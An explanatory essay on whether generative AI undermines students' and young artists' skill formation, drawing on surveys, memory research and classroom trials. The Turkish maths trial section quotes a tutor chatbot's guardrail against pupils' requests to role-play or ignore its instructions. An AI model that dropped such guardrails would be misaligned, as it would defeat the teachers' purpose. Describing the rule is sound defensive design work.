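# Does generative AI erode skill formation in students and young artists, and should its use be limited?

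## What skill formation means and how students use AI now

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or computer code in reply to a written request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Generative AI can solve the equations, write the essays and draw the pictures that teachers set as practice. Teachers, parents, artists and students now disagree about whether its use erodes skill formation, which is the lasting gain through practice in what a person can do without help.

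A pupil who is set twenty practice problems on quadratic equations might photograph the sheet, have a chatbot solve them, and hand in twenty correct answers. An art student assigned a figure study, a drawing of a live model that trains the eye to judge proportion and weight, might type a description into an image generator and submit the result. The teachers don't need the finished work, since the maths teacher already has the answers and the figure study will probably be put away. They set it to develop the students' skills through practice, which both students skipped.

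The same two students could use the same tools differently and still get the practice. The pupil works through the sheet himself, gets stuck on problem eleven and asks the chatbot which line contains the mistake. The drawing student finishes her figure, asks the AI to critique the shoulder and draws the shoulder again.

### The basic terms

Substitution means the AI does the part of the task that would have trained the learner, as when a student hands over all twenty problems. Scaffolding means temporary help, such as a hint or a question, that leaves that part to the learner, as when a student asks about the faulty line. Whether a use is substitution or scaffolding depends on the purpose of the exercise. A pupil writing a history essay loses nothing important by using a spellchecker, but in a spelling lesson the spellchecker does the whole exercise.

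Psychologists use a broader term, cognitive offloading, for passing mental work to an outside tool such as a shopping list or a calculator. Offloading does no damage when the work isn't what the person is trying to learn. An engineering student can use a calculator for long division and still learn everything she came to university to learn, but a nine-year-old who uses one in a long division lesson misses what the lesson is meant to teach.

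Most students use a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, which was not built or restricted for teaching. A school or software company can add guardrails, settings that make the chatbot give hints or questions instead of finished answers. In one experiment in Turkish high schools, for instance, a chatbot gave pupils teacher-designed hints where the unrestricted version would have given them the solution.

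Assisted performance is how well someone does a task while AI is available. It is easy to confuse with performance on an unaided test, which students take without AI after they have used it, and which is the usual measure of what they learned. The pupil with the photographed worksheet scored twenty out of twenty with AI, but he could get any score in an exam without it.

To find out whether AI caused a difference in that second score, researchers prefer a randomised trial, which assigns people to AI or no AI by chance. If students choose for themselves, weaker or busier students may be more likely to use AI, which would distort the comparison. Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran a randomised trial in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They chose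 at random which computer lab could use AI. Everyone then took a knowledge test without AI, and about a week later took a second test and wrote a second essay, again without AI. About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so, so the experiment measures the effect of having access to AI rather than the effect of using it.

Researchers usually report the results of such trials in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's scores are. If about two thirds of a class score within 15 marks of the average, the SD is roughly 15, and an effect of 0.2 SD is 3 marks. That would move an average student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. Using SDs lets researchers compare effects on different tests, such as a Turkish maths exam and an American essay, which they can't do with raw marks.

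### How many students use it

In a nationally representative 2025 survey by RAND, a US research organisation, 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, cites this as evidence that use was already widespread. RAND's follow-up, *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), found that the share of students from middle school to college who use AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that the share rose from 30% to 46% among middle schoolers and from 49% to 63% among high schoolers. It hardly changed among college students, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). The 54% and 48% figures are not directly comparable, because RAND asked about "school" in one case and "homework"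 in the other, and about different age groups.

Other polls of American students give quite different figures. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers from autumn 2025, in which 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) reports that 70% of 13- to 17-year-olds were using AI tools for schoolwork in April and May 2026. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a figure of up to 84% of high school students by mid-2025. Some of the gap between Pew and Common Sense Media is probably growth over half a year, and some comes from wording, because Pew asked about chatbots while Common Sense Media's definition of an AI tool also covers writing assistants and much else. It is safe to say that well over half of American secondary students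 use AI for schoolwork and that the share is rising.

The National Literacy Trust's *Young people and teachers' use of generative AI to support literacy* (2025) reports that the share of 13- to 18-year-olds in Britain who use generative AI fell from 77.1% in 2024 to 66.5% in 2025, but the share using it at least weekly rose from 31.1% to 45.6%. Presumably some who had tried it out of curiosity stopped while others made it a habit. Among those who used it at least monthly, 60.9% used it for homework.

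University students use generative AI most. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 94% had used it to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half the year before that. The 94% counts anyone who has ever done any one item on a list that includes searching the internet with AI, so it is weak evidence of how much students rely on it. Surveys by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, cited in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026), put weekly use among US undergraduates at 57%. Use is still low on some campuses. At St. Olaf College, a US liberal arts college, the *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) found that 28% of students had never used a generative AI tool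 that school year and only 13% had used one often or very often.

### Explaining and producing

Both versions of the maths pupil count as AI users, so usage figures alone don't show how AI affects skills. It is more useful to separate students who get help from students who get the work done for them, and three recent surveys allow a rough split. One is Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's September 2026 poll of 1,003 US college students. Dartmouth's *AI Survey 2026* gives the headline results.

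| Survey | AI helps the student do the work | AI produces the work |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media: US, ages 13–17, spring 2026 (share of those who use AI for schoolwork) | 45% get ideas for how to start; 43% check a finished answer; 40% get feedback on their own answer | 35% get an answer and fix or improve it; 31% reword it to sound like them; 25% use it as it is |
| Stephenson and Armstrong: UK undergraduates, December 2025 (assessed work) | 61% have concepts explained; 39% structure their thoughts | 25% generate text and edit it; 12% put AI text straight in |
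| Dartmouth: US college students, September 2026 | 61% have difficult concepts explained | 11% look for answers to problem sets; 8% paste in text with little editing |

In all three surveys, getting help from AI is more common than getting answers, but many students do both at different times. Among Common Sense Media's teenagers, 63% get answers in at least one of the listed ways and 77% get help without direct answers, so at least 40% must do both. Other students only ask for explanations or only copy answers.

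Copying is also growing. The share of UK undergraduates who have put AI text directly into assessed work rose from 3% to 8% to 12% over three annual surveys. Among British teenagers, 25.1% admitted to "just copying" AI output for homework in 2025, up from 20.9% a year earlier, according to the National Literacy Trust's *Using generative AI to support literacy*.

One of several reasons to read the table with care is that its categories do not map neatly onto substitution and scaffolding. Pew found that 43% of teenagers had used a chatbot to help solve a maths problem, and a pupil who photographs the whole worksheet and one who asks about a single line would both be counted. In the UK, 49% of undergraduates have had AI summarise an article for an assignment. Few people would call that cheating, but it is substitution if the course exists partly to teach students to read difficult articles.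 Conversely, a teenager who gets an answer from AI and then corrects it is doing some thinking, though Common Sense Media objects that the AI has already done the work of arriving at an answer.

Most of these questions also ask whether a student has ever done something, not how much practice the student loses, which is what matters for skill formation. Pew is the exception. It found that 10% of teenagers use chatbots for help with all or most of their schoolwork, 21% with some of it, 23% with a little and 45% with none. If replacing practice with AI does harm skills, the harm should be largest among the 10%.

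In the Dartmouth survey, 8% of US college students said they paste in AI text with little editing, but 50% thought their peers do. For problem-set answers, the figures are 11% and 49%. Students have an obvious reason to under-report their own shortcuts, and gossip can lead them to overstate how often others take them. The true rate for pasted text is presumably between 8% and 50%, which is too wide a range to be very useful.

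Chat logs avoid this problem because they record what students typed. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 56% of the students with AI access asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, 29% asked it to draft text and 23% asked it to edit text. From the conversations, the researchers classed 61% of AI users as working with the AI, 9% as having it do the work for them and 27% as mixing the two. These data are better than survey answers, but they come from one US college. The setting also encouraged good behaviour, because a supervisor was in the room, the students knew that their pay depended on their performance, and the session lasted only an hour. Students working alone with several deadlines may well let the AI do more of the work.

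### Art, music and writing

Far less is known about young artists, meaning children, students and beginners still learning an art. The largest numbers come from play. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 75% of those who use AI have used it to create things such as images, videos, stories, music or apps, and 35% do so at least weekly. Age makes almost no difference, as the figure is 74% among 9- to 12-year-olds. Image and video generators had reached 41% of all children surveyed and 36% of the youngest group. Generating a picture for fun doesn't reduce a child's practice unless it takes time the child would have spent drawing, which the survey did not measure. Music is harder still to assess, because the same survey item covers songs, pictures and apps.

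The shares are smaller for schoolwork. One in five teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use image or video generators for it, and 13% of UK undergraduates have made visuals, audio or other media with AI for assessed work. Both figures cover all subjects, not just art, so they include work such as a biology student's poster.

The limited evidence on art students suggests that they use AI less than other students. At St. Olaf, 39% of fine arts majors had not used AI that year, compared with 21% of majors in natural sciences and mathematics. Among UK undergraduates, only 25% of those in arts and humanities think AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, compared with about 42% of all students. These findings may be connected, since students have less reason to use AI if they expect it to earn poor marks, but fine arts students also have ethical objections to AI that chemistry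 students mostly lack.

Arts SU, the students' union at University of the Arts London, ran three focus groups with 25 students in January 2025. Many used AI at the start of a project, to list artists who work in a certain style, summarise readings or mock up an idea, but were much warier of using it for the art itself. One fashion student had AI create the image she had in mind because that was quicker than making it herself. This is sensible offloading for a marketing brief, but someone learning to draw garments would miss the practice, as in the figure study example. The students volunteered and received vouchers for taking part, so this small sample cannot show how common such cases are.

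Writing is both a school skill and an art. Pew found that 35% of American teenagers had used chatbots to edit something they wrote for school, and 39.5% of British teenagers who use AI at least monthly use it to improve their vocabulary. Children seem to start writing stories with AI at a young age. In *Children and young people's use of AI to support literacy in 2024* (2024), slightly more 8- to 13-year-olds than older teenagers said they used it to write stories and poems.

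### What the evidence has to answer

Students who use AI may hand in better work and still learn less, so only an unaided test can show whether AI harms their learning, ideally some time after the lesson and with a comparison group that had no AI. Such studies are scarce. Barnard and colleagues cite a review that found more than 800 papers on AI in schools but only 20 high-quality causal studies, most of them about short-term task performance.

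The effect of AI on skill may depend on how students use it, so an average across all students could hide a loss among those who copy and a gain among those who ask questions. Contractor and Reyes used their logs to sort students by what they did. Their comparison is informative but not conclusive, because the students chose how to use the AI, and those who copied may have been less interested to begin with. A firmer answer requires researchers to assign the kind of use at random, for example by giving one class a chatbot with guardrails and another the ordinary version.

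Even if substitution does stop skills from forming, limits on AI help only if they change what students do, and they may also take away the explanations that most students say they use AI for. Enforcement is already a problem. Common Sense Media found that 44% of American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had encountered a block on an AI tool on a school network or device, and 59% of those had switched to a device of their own.

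## Why letting AI do the work could stop a skill from forming

The argument that substitution harms learning has five steps:

1. People build a skill by practising, and the practice has to take some effort.
2. Teachers set essays, problem sheets and figure studies so that students get that practice.
3. Teachers grade what students hand in, because they rarely see the practice itself.
4. AI can produce something good enough to hand in.
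5. Students can therefore get the grade with much less effort, and those who do so learn less.

Any of these steps could be wrong, or could apply to writing essays but not to drawing. Psychologists tested the first step long before ChatGPT existed.

### Why practice has to take effort

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, found that students recognised more words on an immediate test if they had produced the words themselves instead of reading them. They gave 24 students at the University of Toronto 100 cards each. Some students read a pair of words such as "rapid" and "fast". Others saw only "rapid" and the letter "f", knew the answer had to be a synonym, and produced "fast" themselves. Everyone said both words aloud, so the groups differed only in where the second word came from.

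A later experiment in the same paper is more relevant to AI. Producing the second word of a pair helped students recognise that word but not the first, which they had only read. With a different kind of memory test, the benefit spread beyond the part they had produced themselves. These are small effects on lists of words. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* extends the finding to arithmetic and to learning made-up words, which are a little closer to schoolwork.

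In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 180 undergraduates a short passage about the sun or sea otters. One group reread it for four five-minute periods. Another group read it for one period, then spent three periods writing down everything they could remember, with no feedback. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled 83% of the passage and the self-testers 71%. A week later, the rereaders recalled 40% and the self-testers 61%, even though the rereaders had gone through the text about 14 times and the self-testers only three or four times.

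The rereaders were also more confident, though they went on to forget more. When asked how well they would remember the passage in a week, they gave an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for the self-testers. A student who reads a clear explanation from a chatbot is in much the same position as the rereaders, and may well feel that she has learned the topic. If she asks the chatbot to quiz her, she is testing herself, as the other group did.

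Robert Bjork, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, coined the term "desirable difficulty" in 1994 for obstacles of this kind, which slow learners down but help them remember. Bjork and Bjork (2021) stress the word "desirable" because many difficulties do no good. According to *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (Bjork, 2016), having to produce an answer helps only if the learner knows enough to succeed. A pupil who has no idea how to start a problem gains little from staring at it for half an hour. If a chatbot's hint gets him started and he does the rest himself, he gets practice he would otherwise have missed. The research on effort is therefore a reason to worry about chatbots giving finished answers, but also to welcome some kinds of help.

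### The pull to hand the task over

Microsoft (2025), which sells AI tools, acknowledges in a review of the evidence on learning that industry adopted AI mainly for productivity, while educators have other priorities, such as critical thinking.

Still, some exercises may not need protecting. Finkelstein (2025), in *A principled way to think about AI in education*, asks whether students still need to learn the syntax of a programming language or write essays independently. If students don't need to do an exercise themselves, handing it to AI is harmless. Finkelstein wants teachers to decide which activities students must do themselves, which is hard because many teachers have never had to explain what a given essay was for.

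Grading is also a problem because university staff use the quality of the writing as a proxy for how well the student understands the subject and can argue, according to Sparrow and Flenady (2025) in *Bullshit universities*. They blame this partly on large classes, which leave staff little time for each essay. The proxy was imperfect but tolerable when few people could write a fluent essay on a subject they knew nothing about, but now anyone can get one from ChatGPT in seconds.

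The substitutional temptation is the pull to hand a training task to AI because the reward for the product comes now and the lost skill shows only later. Conditions often favor it. Harvard's *When "Help" Becomes A Shortcut* (2025) points out that the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude offered college students free premium access during finals in spring 2025, when students were short of time and had assignments they saw little value in. In a KPMG survey cited in Kelly and Burkell's *A new kind of cognitive tool* (2025), 45% of Canadian students said their first instinct on getting an assignment was to use AI instead of writing a first draft themselves.

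Good intentions may not be enough. In *The Cookie Box Principle*, Brake uses a children's story in which Frog and Toad cannot stop eating cookies until Frog throws them all to the birds to argue that people overestimate their power to resist. Students also have trouble seeing what they are giving up. Bjork and Bjork (2023) write in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction* that good ways of learning often go against learners' intuitions. The overconfident rereaders are an example.

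*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) sets out a test of whether students use AI to learn or to do their work for them. If they use it to master the subject, their grades should rise by similar amounts in courses that rely on supervised exams and in courses that rely on take-home essays. If AI is doing the work for them, grades should rise more in courses where they can use it without supervision.

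### A model of the student's choice

Contractor and Reyes wrote down a small economic model of this choice to explain the results of their experiment. A student has to learn about a topic and write an essay on it. She chooses how much effort to put into research, $r$, and how much into writing, $w$. Both add to her knowledge, $K$, and writing also produces the essay, which has quality $Q$:

$$K = \theta_r r + \theta_w w \qquad\qquad Q = w + \phi K$$

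Here $\theta_r$ and $\theta_w$ are the knowledge she gains from a unit of each kind of effort, and $\phi$ is how much of her knowledge shows in the essay. She values a unit of knowledge at $\omega_K$ and a unit of essay quality at $\omega_Q$. Effort reduces her total value by $(r^2 + w^2)/2\mu$, so each extra unit takes away more than the last, and a student with a higher $\mu$ finds effort easier. She picks the $r$ and $w$ that leave her with the most value.

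AI enters the model in two ways. Used as a tutor, it raises the student's return to research from $\theta_r$ to $\theta_r + \tau$, because she can ask about whatever confuses her. Used as a writer, it gives her an essay of quality $\bar{Q}$ and saves her time that she values at $v$. If she lets it write, she may still read and take notes out of interest, but what she learns no longer improves the essay, so she puts less effort into research as well as writing.

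In this example with made-up numbers, $\theta_r$, $\theta_w$, $\phi$, $\omega_K$, $\omega_Q$ and $\mu$ all equal 1, the tutoring gain $\tau$ is 0.5, and the quality of the AI's essay is 7. Ruth and Dan are the same except that Ruth has nothing else to do that evening ($v = 0$) and Dan has a match to get to ($v = 1$).

| | Either student without AI | Ruth, who uses AI as a tutor and writes the essay | Dan, who uses AI as a tutor and lets it write the essay |
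|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Writing effort | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Knowledge gained | 5 | 7.5 | 3.25 |
| Quality of the essay | 8 | 10.5 | 7 |

With the same tutor, Ruth learns 50% more than she would without AI, and Dan learns about a third less. Dan even hands in a worse essay than he would have written without AI, which he accepts because it took him so little effort.

With these numbers, a student delegates once the quality of the AI's essay plus the value of the saved time reaches 7.375. That sum is 8 for Dan and 7 for Ruth, so only Dan delegates. If next year's AI writes an essay of quality 8, Ruth will delegate too, and her knowledge will drop from 7.5 to 3.25. She would keep writing her own essays only if the tutoring also improved, from 0.5 to about 0.64. So a better AI could make her learn more or less, depending on whether its explanations or its finished essays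 improve faster.

The student who cares only about the grade does worst. Even if she places almost no value on knowledge, she learns about 3 units without AI, because she can't write a good essay otherwise. If she delegates to AI, she learns almost nothing. Contractor and Reyes argue that before AI, real students who wanted only the grade also had to read and write to get it, and learned along the way.

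Contractor and Reyes assume that writing teaches students something when they make $\theta_w$ positive, so their model cannot show that it does. The model also treats delegation as all or nothing, while many students let AI write some paragraphs and write others themselves. And $K$ is knowledge of the topic, which is only part of what an essay is for. Ruth is a clear success in the model, but Kelly and Burkell argue that a student who has AI explain a difficult concept misses the practice of working through a long, hard text and drawing her own inferences, and $K$ doesn't measure that.

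### Does the loss feed on itself?

In the model a student faces one assignment, but the damage could build up over several years if students who lean on AI become less able to work without it. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle. A student offloads her thinking to AI and gets less practice at reasoning. She overestimates how much she has learned and comes to trust the AI too much. She then makes fewer decisions of her own, loses confidence, grows anxious and depends on the AI more. Schools can make this worse by monitoring students heavily or leaving the rules unclear.

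To see whether students recognise this risk, researchers analysed 49 essays by International Baccalaureate students at three schools in German-speaking Switzerland. The students, whose median age was 17, answered the question "Does using AI change what it means to learn?" The researchers used only first drafts, which were written without AI. In 39 essays (80%), students linked reliance on AI to reduced thinking. One wrote of not feeling "the need to actually engage my brain". Only 8 described AI that deepens thinking, though 26 named at least one way AI could support their thinking, such as asking questions or giving feedback without the solution.

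The 80% is a share of essays, so it reflects what these students believe, or at least what they chose to argue. A 17-year-old writing for school about whether AI changes learning knows which answer sounds thoughtful. Nobody measured whether the students thought less. Favero and colleagues call the group illustrative and make no claim about students elsewhere. They also say the evidence is weak for the link that closes the loop. Without that link there is no cycle, and each use of AI would take some practice away from the student, but the loss would not grow.

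Contractor and Reyes's model suggests one way that delegating could lead to more delegating. The point at which a student delegates is proportional to $\mu$, her ease with effort. If Ruth found effort twice as hard, she would hand over the essay once the AI's version reached a quality of about 3.7 instead of 7.4. So if a term of delegating left her out of practice and made essays feel harder, she would delegate more readily the next term. This is plausible, but their data don't support it. The students who had AI do the work for them had scored higher on the initial test than those who used it for explanations, though only a handful of students had AI do the work.

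### Drawing, music and fiction

The laboratory research concerns words and facts, so it is only indirect evidence about learning to draw. But the need for practice probably applies even more strongly to art. A student can learn a good deal about the French Revolution from someone else's summary, but to learn to draw a hand she has to draw it, see that the fingers are too long, and draw it again until she notices the mistake before she makes it. A musician trains the ear similarly, by playing a phrase and hearing that it was late.

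Grades matter less for young artists, because many of them draw at home for nobody in particular. In the model, a student who gets no reward for the product has no reason to try less when AI can make it. But children often want the product. A nine-year-old who wants a picture of a dragon for her bedroom wall can get a better one from an image generator than she could draw in a month, so she is as tempted as any student with a deadline. A child who draws because she likes drawing is much less likely to be tempted.

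How much of the work AI can do also depends on the art. An image generator can make a figure study, a chatbot can write a short story, and software can make a recording for a composition student. But AI can't play the piano for a pupil whose teacher is sitting next to him, so each weekly lesson tests what he can do unaided. Performers are therefore better protected than painters or writers, at least while they learn in person.

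Kelly and Burkell's account of writing also fits fiction, the art closest to the essay. They argue that writers discover what they want to say by putting down a sentence, reading it, finding it wrong and changing it. A student who gives ChatGPT her plot and then polishes its draft skips most of the trying and rejecting of sentences by which writers learn to write, even though the plot is hers and she may feel that the story is too. The same reasoning applies to ideas, since Kelly and Burkell point out that coming up with them is itself a skill that students strengthen through practice. Many of the art students in Arts SU's focus groups used AI at the start of a project, when they could be getting that practice.

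One participant in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) wanted AI built into drawing software that would fix proportions and lighting. That would take away the practice in both that a beginner gets from a figure study. The paper suggests instead that AI give feedback in areas with clear standards, such as anatomy, and avoid prescribing style, which would leave the redrawing to the student.

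Copying an image by hand can also build drawing skill, even when AI made the image. In *Exploring the Usage of Generative AI for Group Project-Based Offline Art Courses* (2025), a study of elementary schools, one art teacher thought it acceptable for pupils who draw badly to copy an AI image made from their own ideas, since copying trains their basic skills. Art students have long copied other people's drawings for this purpose. Another teacher wanted pupils to hand in the AI images with the finished artwork, to check whether they had simply copied them. This teacher was probably concerned with invention rather than drawing skill, so both teachers could be right.

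### The reply from calculators and cameras

Calculators raised similar fears when they reached American classrooms in the 1970s. Critics called them a crutch, and in a survey by the magazine *Mathematics Teacher*, 72% of respondents opposed giving them to seventh graders. Supporters replied that pupils freed from long division could spend the time on harder and more interesting problems. Calculators are now a normal part of maths lessons, and Kelly and Burkell, who worry about AI, concede that there is a lack of evidence that calculators made students worse at arithmetic. This is a reason to be cautious about predicting the loss of a skill from argument alone.

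They answer that AI is more like a navigation system than a calculator. A calculator does a small, routine part of a task and leaves the student to set up the problem, while a navigation system does nearly the whole task and leaves the driver to follow instructions. Miola and colleagues reviewed the research and found that people who rely more on GPS know their surroundings less well and rate their own sense of direction lower. The influence seems to run both ways, since people with a poor sense of direction also use GPS more. Favero and colleagues fear a similar loop with AI, though these correlations cannot show how much of the weakness GPS caused.

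A student can use generative AI like a calculator, by having it check her spelling, or like a navigation system, by having it write the essay. Kelly and Burkell think having it write the essay is worse than anything GPS does, because the student hands over analysis and invention, the skills schools most want to teach. *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), a study of a design classroom, also distinguishes AI from earlier classroom technology by the scale and scope of its automation.

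Kelly and Burkell also point to whether people learn a skill before they start using a tool for it. Pupils usually learn arithmetic before they get a calculator, while new drivers who start with GPS may never learn to find their way. This seems the stronger of their two points because it explains why calculators did so little harm and applies to routine skills as well as advanced ones. It also distinguishes an experienced illustrator who uses an image generator from a 12-year-old who has never learned to draw without one.

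The strongest point in the comparison between AI and calculators is that saved effort can go into harder skills, but someone has to make sure it does. Once pupils had calculators, maths teachers could set harder problems, and pupils had to solve them to get their marks. A student who saves an hour on an essay by using AI may spend it on something unrelated, such as a sports match. A teacher who lets students draft with AI could ask for a longer project, or an argument they can defend in class. Students would then need to judge the AI's draft, and it is unclear how they would learn to do that if they had never written a bad draft themselves and worked out what was wrong with it.

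The camera is a more encouraging precedent for art. It took over recording what people looked like, and photography became an art with its own skills, such as framing and timing. People who wanted to draw still learned by drawing. Perhaps image generators will follow the same course. *Aesthetic Experience and Educational Value in Co-creating Art with Generative AI* (2025), a survey of young learners, concludes that the educational value of making art with AI lies more in higher-order thinking than in technique. But the survey was small and relied on self-reports, and the students who reread in Roediger and Karpicke's study show how badly people can judge their own learning.

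Tools also differ in how much practice they leave to the student. A student who takes fifty photographs of the same street has to decide each time where to stand and when to press the button. If she asks an image generator for fifty pictures of a street, she practises describing what she wants and choosing between the results. Those are real skills, but they probably won't teach her to notice the light on an actual street.

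## Trials in classrooms and training programmes

If substitution harms learning, students should do well while they have AI and badly once it is gone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, working paper 2024, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) tested this on nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey.

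### The Turkish maths trial

The trial ran in autumn 2023 in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. According to the team's first working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the teacher began each session by reviewing a topic, such as combinatorics, on the board. The pupils then worked through practice problems and took an exam with books and laptops closed, in which every problem closely resembled one they had just practised. The practice and the exam both counted towards their grades.

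The classes differed only in the practice period. Some had just their notes and textbook. Others had a laptop with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that was instructed to help with the problem on the screen. The rest had GPT Tutor, which gave hints. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The school places pupils in ordinary classes at random, so the groups were similar at the start. The main analysis leaves out honours classes, which the school does not fill at random.

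GPT Tutor was an ordinary chatbot with much longer instructions. For every practice problem, teachers at the school wrote out the solution, the mistakes pupils were likely to make and how to respond to each one. One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The instructions gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps. If a pupil had not started, the chatbot was to ask what he knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If he said the slope was 2, it was to warn him that the equation had to be rearranged to show the slope, which is 2/3.

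The researchers added general rules that required the chatbot to ask for the pupil's own work before helping, give as little information as possible at first, and never provide the full solution, even if the pupil asked it to play a role or ignore its instructions. A pupil who typed in a correct answer with no working had to explain it.

Independent graders marked the work. The table gives average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.

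| | Notes and textbook only | GPT Base (plain chatbot) | GPT Tutor (hints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems, with AI for the two chatbot groups | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam.

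Exam scores were generally low, so the 17% loss amounts to only a little over 5 marks out of 100, or about 0.2 SD. The true loss could plausibly be anything from 1 mark to nearly 10. For GPT Tutor, the plausible range is from about 3 marks worse to 2 marks better, which rules out a large gain as well as a large loss.

### How the pupils used the chatbots

Bastani and colleagues kept every message, and the most common one to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" In all but a small fraction of its conversations, pupils asked for the answer or just pasted in the question. Pupils with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem than those with GPT Base, and sent more as the term went on. They also spent 13% longer with the chatbot and were much more likely to ask for help with a step or try an answer of their own.

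GPT Base was also often wrong. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. It made logical errors in 42% of its replies and arithmetic errors in 8%. The pupils may therefore have done badly in the exam because the chatbot had taught them wrong methods.

The researchers could check whether GPT Base's errors caused the harm, because each exam problem had a matching practice problem. Where GPT Base tended to get the logic wrong, pupils lost marks in practice, but the researchers found no evidence that they lost extra marks on the matching exam problem. Arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much as logical errors did. Pupils who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors, since they knew arithmetic well. Both results suggest that pupils copied the solutions.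 There was weak evidence that arithmetic errors carried over to the exam, so errors may have caused a little of the harm.

Chatbots now get far more of these problems right. That would raise the practice scores of pupils who copy their answers, but it would not help those pupils in the exam if copying caused the loss there.

Pupils misjudged the effect on their learning, much like the rereaders in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than other pupils, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, though they hadn't. It is less clear which pupils lost the most. According to Microsoft's review, the weakest did, but the first working paper reports little or no evidence that the effect differed between types of pupil.

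Pupils sat the exam straight after the practice, so the trial measured what they learned in one session, not what they remembered months later. It also can't show which part of GPT Tutor helped, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It had correct solutions from teachers, and it didn't give pupils the answers. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering", so a better tutor might have produced a gain.

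### Trials that found gains

Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave students in a university physics course an AI tutor built for teaching. The students learned more from it, in less time, than from active learning in class, where students work on problems during the lesson instead of only listening. This is a demanding comparison, because active learning is itself a good way to teach. Contractor and Reyes note that students chose how long to spend, so the result combines how much they learned per minute with how many minutes they spent. Learning more in a shorter session is a good result either way, but this one covers only a few physics topics and university students.

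In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) ran a six-week after-school programme in which teachers guided secondary pupils through English exercises with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot. These pupils improved more than pupils who did not take part. The comparison group had no extra English lessons, so the gain includes the effect of the extra hours and of the teachers. According to Microsoft's review, pupils who were already doing well gained the most and those from poorer households the least.

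The largest recent trial of this type, described in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), took place in 48 maths classes in grades 7 and 8 at 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the classes to use Guided Learning, a setting in Google's Gemini chatbot that asks questions and explains step by step. Teachers were to use it in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours. The other classes had their usual lessons.

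Pupils used the chatbot in lessons led by a teacher, who set the aims and wrote the opening prompts. The pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up. Teachers in both groups had the same one-day training, so training alone can't explain a difference between the groups.

At the end of the trial, the Guided Learning classes scored 0.258 SD higher on a maths test, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, but that figure is large partly because pupils in poorer countries typically progress slowly from year to year. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils, and the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, lists 1,423 in the final comparison. According to the registry entry, the loss of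 about a fifth of the pupils was not linked to which group they were in.

The chat logs look very different from the Turkish ones. Pupils mainly sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave a direct solution in about 2% of its messages. It is impossible to say whether the software, the teacher in the room or the partner sharing the tablet caused this, because every pupil had all three.

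Pupils who started with higher scores gained much more. The benefit was 0.195 standard deviations (SD) larger for each SD that a pupil initially scored above average. Taken at face value, this means that a pupil who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, while a pupil who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held some pupils back.

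Google was testing its own product, which is a reason for caution, but the design addresses the most obvious concerns. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, and an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. Google also says it is running a series of these trials in several countries and will publish as it goes. This report will be more convincing if Google publishes the later ones whatever the results.

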